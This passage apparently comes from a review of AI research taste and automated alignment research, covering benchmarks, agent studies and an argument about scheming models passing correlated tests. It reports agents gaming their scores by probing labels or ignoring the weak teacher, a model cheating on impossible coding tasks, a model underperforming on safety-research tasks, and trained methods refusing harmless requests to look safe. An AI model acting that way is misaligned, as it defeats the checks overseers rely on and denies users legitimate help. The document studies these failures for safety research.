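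Zhong and colleagues argue that proposals with no human counterpart are weaker ideas rather than opportunities researchers have overlooked. Reviewers expected these proposals to succeed less often than matched ones (47 against 54), but the overall ratings were nearly the same, at 38 and 39, and each figure is based on only 48 proposals. The claim may be true of unmatched proposals on average, but it doesn't justify discarding a particular one.

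The tasks in the two fields also differ. A study design in political science is a way of getting evidence from events that have already happened, and a trained reader can judge much of it on paper. An approach in machine learning is often a new method, and researchers have to build it to learn whether it works. To measure the effect of the field separately, someone would have to give the same models both tasks and grade the results the same way.

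There is less conflict over questions than the two headlines suggest, because the models in IdeaTaste covered a community's directions mainly when the researchers assigned topics. Zhong and colleagues labelled the tasks and methods in research on automating science and compared the human papers with an equal number of proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| | Different tasks | Different methods | Different combinations |
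|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Model told only the area | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Model shown the most common tasks and methods | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Model given a topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Model given a topic and earlier AI proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

When the model chose for itself, it worked on fewer than a fifth as many tasks as the human researchers did. Showing it a map of the field hardly helped. It covered most of the human tasks only when a person or program gave it topics, and choosing topics is already part of choosing problems. This result covers one model in one area, but like SnyderBench, it suggests that models are still weak at choosing what to study.

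### The hypothesis that nothing happens

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies to use human judges, reports that models also leave out a whole class of questions. The team invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge ideas based on their own papers. A model extracted each paper's central puzzle and background, but not its hypotheses, and 26 models then proposed hypotheses. Each scientist rated five of these from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

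The models were given the puzzle, so this tests their hypotheses and not their ability to find problems. The clearest result concerns null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug makes no difference. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

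The likely reason is that scientists rarely publish null results, so few appear in models' training data. Training models to please people may also contribute, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses. Neither giving models more background from the paper nor letting them search the web closed the gap. The human figure may not be a fair comparison, because the scientists often had preliminary results, and someone who has already seen an effect fail to appear can predict its absence much more easily than a model can.

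The scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses that seemed probable, and they gave probability about two and a half times as much weight as novelty. They also preferred hypotheses similar to their existing work. The model's list already omits most null hypotheses, and a scientist who picks from it may narrow it further by passing over the more surprising ideas.

Bao and colleagues found the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability in the social sciences. This fits the weak questions in SnyderBench, but the differences between fields were small, and social scientists may simply rate more strictly. All the scientists knew the ideas came from AI, and more highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue them, even though they didn't rate them as less novel or less likely to be true. The survey excluded most computer science, so it provides little direct evidence about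 AI research.

AI judges agreed little with the scientists (their ratings never correlated above .35) and gave nearly every idea a fairly good score. Two of them rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.3 to 6.2 and 6.7 to 4.4). These were older models, and Bao and colleagues have no human ratings of the authors' hypotheses for comparison. Still, the results are a reason for caution about Kanke's study, where AI models decided which proposals were valuable.

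A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Given two biology hypotheses rated by the same scientist, it was right 69% of the time about which one the scientist had rated more novel. This kind of scientific taste seems learnable, but a model trained this way would also learn the scientists' preference for familiar ideas.

### What carries over to alignment

None of the five benchmarks measured how well models choose alignment problems. The closest items were a TasteVal problem on making models resist adversarial prompts, which had a fixed score, and one of Kanke's seven papers, on whether enterprise assistants can be trusted under pressure. In TASTE, the nearest test in AI safety, models judge proposals but don't come up with questions.

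Models in TasteVal benefited most from a score showing whether an experiment had worked, and alignment has no such score. The drop when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule is therefore probably a better guide to how models would do in alignment than the multiplier of 2.3, even though it comes from four problems and may be due to chance. Even with the rule hidden, the models still knew which problem they were working on.

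Building an alignment version of the other tests would be difficult. If researchers scored models by how well they anticipated the field's next papers, as in IdeaTaste, a model could score well by favoring easy problems if the field was moving toward them. If researchers relied on expert graders, as in SnyderBench, they would need experts who agree about which questions matter, and the safety researchers in TASTE mostly didn't agree about proposals.

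For now, the results support giving AI assistants well-specified problems and leaving the choice of problem to people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue for a similar division. They built agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and suggest that handing over such work would free people for vaguer and riskier projects. This argument assumes that people choose those projects well, but nobody has shown that they do either.

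When a researcher asks a model for ideas, it makes sense to request several and read the whole list, because the first is likely to be the most obvious and may be the one that other people's agents will also propose. The model's own ranking of the ideas adds little. Assigning different topics in separate requests should produce a wider range of ideas than repeating the same open question.

The researcher should also write the null hypotheses. Someone testing a new kind of honesty training might ask an AI assistant what effects the training could have, and get a list of ways it changes behaviour. The most important possibility may be that the training changes nothing when the trained model believes nobody is watching, and the assistant is unlikely to suggest that unless asked.

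## Does automating alignment research pull it toward what can be measured?

AI agents can now take some alignment research from an idea to a tested method. But in the main studies so far, people had already formulated the problem and supplied a score. The agents therefore work only where success is measurable, and nobody has yet shown whether this frees people to work on other problems or draws them away from those problems.

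### Ten failures with a score

An early example is the agent that Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built to reduce a given safety failure, such as sycophancy or political bias, by training the model further. Five months later Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a larger system. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, and small open models that exhibit them. Then, for each failure, the system runs a loop:

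1. Four agents survey earlier work and write a shared summary of known methods.
2. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, read the summary and a leaderboard of results so far. Each picks a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checks the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
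5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result where all five agents can see it.
6. The agent starts again, remembering only what it wrote in a file of notes. The loop runs for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

The score for one benchmark is

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

which is the share of the gap to perfection that the method closes. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of the gap on three benchmarks, its total is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.43. If it does nothing for the third, its total is zero, so an agent can't win by improving on one benchmark alone.

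| Failure | Share of gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They did better than no training in almost every comparison on Petri, an audit in which another model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

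Chen and colleagues report that although scores improved, the trained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The scores don't reflect this decline. The system rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but this check could miss a drop of 10 points.

Past some point, a higher leaderboard score also stopped improving safety. On the deception audit, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method only to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so the levelling off may be partly noise. But it is what one would expect if the second half of the agents' score gains came from learning the benchmarks.

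### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest favoured the agents because they could see their scores and try again about 150 times, whereas the researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The geometric mean increased this advantage, because an idea that failed on one benchmark scored zero and the researcher couldn't fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

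Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. These figures compare the agents' best method in each run with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The costs are easier to compare, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

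In another test, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own training method in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The test supports this only for choosing a training method, because people had already decided which failure to fix and how to measure it.

### Weak teachers and a production model

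Wen and colleagues had earlier given agents a harder problem with an equally clear score. In this problem, a small, weak model labels some data, and a larger, stronger model learns from the labels, including the mistakes. This simulates people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the fraction of the performance gap between the two models that the larger one recovers. For example, the weak model might get 60% of answers right, and the larger model might get 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the larger model gets 75% after learning from the weak model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75, of the gap.

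Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. The human baseline is again easy to beat, since the researchers were tuning published methods and the agents could invent new ones.

The gains carried over unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method, found on chat data, recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's own preferences too crudely, and they tried only one idea. There is no evidence yet that such methods work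 in production, though this trial doesn't prove that they fail there.

In a later attempt, on a model closer to production, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the result on that same audit, while Anthropic's full training had to prepare the model for much else.

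The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method hoping for a lucky score.

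### How much depends on the choice of score

Agents can raise a benchmark score substantially while making little progress on the underlying problem. Chen and colleagues let one team of agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of several. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three larger teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark and improved on it, but each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on the measures the team hadn't seen.

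Some of those methods looked safe simply because they refused more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had to add a separate check to reject these methods. So the value of hundreds of experiments depended on decisions people made before the agents started. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which this report calls problem formulation.

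### The argument that automation could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the parts of alignment research without a good score could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage them. The four researchers work at UK AISI. Their argument has six steps:

1. Developers need an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden aim. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
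2. Somebody making this estimate must do tasks that have no clear test of success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Examples are deciding what an honesty test reveals about a more capable model, combining results that overlap, and steering a whole body of research.
3. The results will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents do the work.
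4. Errors will be harder to find in agents' work. Training for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, copies of one model share blind spots, and there will be far more work to check. Some arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.
5. In most fields, later results expose earlier errors. In alignment, the later result might be a catastrophe caused by a model that everyone thought was safe.
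6. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and human feedback can't teach them to. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or split a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Neither approach is ready.

An invented example shows why overlapping results matter. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. A safe model passes every test, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If ten tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so there is about a 0.1% chance that a model that passes all ten is scheming.

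Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, every model passes. A scheming model therefore passes all ten with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.201, and the chance that a passing model is scheming is 0.201 ÷ 1.201, or 17%. Another thousand tests of the same kind would leave that chance at about 17%. To lower it much further, someone would have to devise a test that doesn't rely on the assumption.

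### Replies to the argument

Chen and colleagues defend their study by pointing out that the premise about human judgement doesn't apply to work with an objective score, where a benchmark score determines whether a method works. But people had to use judgement to choose the benchmarks, and the single-benchmark teams show the effects of choosing poorly.

Another reply is that people will trust AI-written research less. If everyone knows that a million AI papers contain many errors, they may change their minds only as much as they would after a few thousand human papers. The main loss would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This seems right for a sceptical reader with time to spare, but it is less reassuring when a company has a release date to meet and its reviewers have thousands of results to get through.

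Engineers who test safety-critical machines have another partial answer. They list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests have covered, so a reviewer can check the coverage instead of relying on a vague judgement. But coverage doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

The weakest premise is that agents' errors will be harder to catch than people's. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to believe it, but their evidence from current models consists of errors that people did catch. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. They propose a direct test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them.

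The argument may also understate the danger, because everyone could share a bad framing of the problem. Before 2008, analysts priced mortgage-backed securities with correlations from years in which house prices had only risen. They could have combined their results perfectly and still been wrong. They needed somebody with a reason to question the framing, and a research loop that starts from fixed benchmarks has no step for this.

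### Freed for the rest, or drawn away?

Agents could free people for the vaguer, riskier projects that Wen and colleagues have in mind, but only if laboratories use the time saved for that work.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory has ten researchers. Six work on scored problems, in two projects of three people each, and four work on everything else. Agents then reduce the staff a scored project needs from three people to one.

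| Scored projects | People on scored projects | People on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 2, as before | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The agents free up people's time only if the number of scored projects grows less than threefold. It could grow more, because scored projects now take few resources and produce a visible result within two days, which are the conditions that lead to the streetlight effect. If designing evaluations is the new bottleneck, laboratories will also want people to turn more problems into scores, and may pass over problems that can't be scored well.

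On the other hand, work on scored problems can stop producing gains. In the deception audit, the methods above the middle of the leaderboard added no measurable improvement, and a manager might well respond by moving people elsewhere. Progress on scored problems could also make other problems easier to score. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods would let developers train agents on tasks that are hard to verify, such as scoping a research project. Nobody seems to have published data on how researchers' hours have shifted since the agents were introduced, so automation may or may not be pulling their work toward what can be measured.

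It is easier to predict which problems the agents themselves will work on, because they need a benchmark and quick results. They can't work on failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. At 30 minutes of training per attempt, a team can try 150 methods in two days, but it might manage only a handful if the failure appears only after a model has worked for several days. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect alignment to progress more slowly than capabilities.

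*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that an agent improving a model's coding can check whether the code runs, but an agent testing whether a powerful model would seize control can't safely give the model a chance to do so. OpenAI has also found that a model performed worse on tasks framed as safety research. If this proved common, it would put safety research at a further disadvantage.

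### Narrower science, crowded agents

Science may already be narrowing as researchers adopt AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million natural science papers in a 2026 *Nature* article. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted research covered about 5% less topical range.

These are associations, and AI use may not have caused the narrowing. Productive scientists with large laboratories may have adopted AI first, and because AI is most useful in fields that already have plenty of data, researchers may have adopted it because of the topics they already studied. The study also covers decades of machine learning, mostly from long before research agents existed. It is reasonable evidence that AI use and narrower topics go together, but weak evidence about how agents will affect alignment research.

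Agents also tend to converge on the same ideas within a single problem. When Wen and colleagues gave nine agents no particular direction, most soon settled on a few ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. The team then gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents kept exploring different approaches, improved faster and ended with a higher score.

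The same remedy failed in the August study. Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents working on jailbreaks a different human idea, and measured variety by sorting the proposed methods into eight families. At first their proposals were as varied as if they had used 3.7 families equally, compared with 2.8 for agents that shared one idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, every group's variety fell to the equivalent of 1.3 families, and the agents that had received no human ideas finished slightly ahead.

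The form of the instructions may explain the difference. Wen and colleagues also gave agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and these agents did much worse than those given vague directions. A vague direction leaves an agent room to adapt, but an agent given a specific idea may abandon it as soon as another approach scores better on the leaderboard. The studies also used different problems and different versions of Claude, which could explain the difference too.

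Crowding isn't always a problem. In the August runs, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the time, then refined what they had found. Scientists do something similar before and during a hot streak. Converging on the best method is efficient if the score measures the right thing, but otherwise all the agents make the same mistake, and their results overlap in the way that Bowkis and colleagues warn about.

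Chen and colleagues tried to increase variety by having a model reject any proposal it didn't find surprising enough. Benchmark scores held steady or improved. On the audit, the surprising method aimed at reducing power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the surprising method for sycophancy was worse. Two behaviors are too few to show whether such a filter is worth using in general, though the power-seeking result shows that many agents can miss a better method.

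### Dividing the work

**Listing alternative formulations** is a good job for agents, as long as a person chooses among them. Models in Kanke's rTaste study tended to write their most obvious idea first, so a researcher worried that a model has hidden aims could make separate requests for a behavioural test, a measurement inside the network, and a story in which both fail. The vague starting points in the weak-to-strong study support this approach.

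**Searching prior work** also suits agents, because a researcher can check their findings against the papers. In single runs on sycophancy without internet access, agents with a literature review closed 29% of the gap and those without one closed 21%. Repeated runs varied by more than this difference, so the benefit is uncertain. A review may also steer everyone toward the same method. About 98% of the proposed methods for sycophancy used one published technique, so it is worth asking specifically for approaches that failed or that nobody followed up.

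Nobody seems to have directly tested agents on **attacking the case for a project's importance**. Models judged proposals poorly in TASTE and SoundnessBench, so an agent's verdict that a project matters is worth little. Its objections can still be useful, because a researcher can check them without trusting the agent. A good approach is to ask the agent to assume that the project succeeds completely and explain why no developer would act differently.

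People should still choose the metric, even if agents help build it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a flaw in a metric spreads to all the research that optimises it, and they expect flaws in agent-written metrics to be harder to spot. Chen and colleagues' results support using several benchmarks from different sources and keeping at least one hidden from the agents.

**Setting the agenda** should stay with people too, although the evidence is thinner. In SnyderBench, graders still preferred an experienced scholar's questions to those of most models. Chen and colleagues found that human guidance made no difference, but their agents never chose which failure to study, so this finding doesn't count against people setting the agenda. Bowkis and colleagues expect people eventually to act like a funding body, judging research that agents propose and carry out. People might then choose only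 from what agents offer, which will mostly be problems with a score. A research group can guard against this by first writing its own list of important problems and deciding how many people will work on those where agents' work can't yet be scored.
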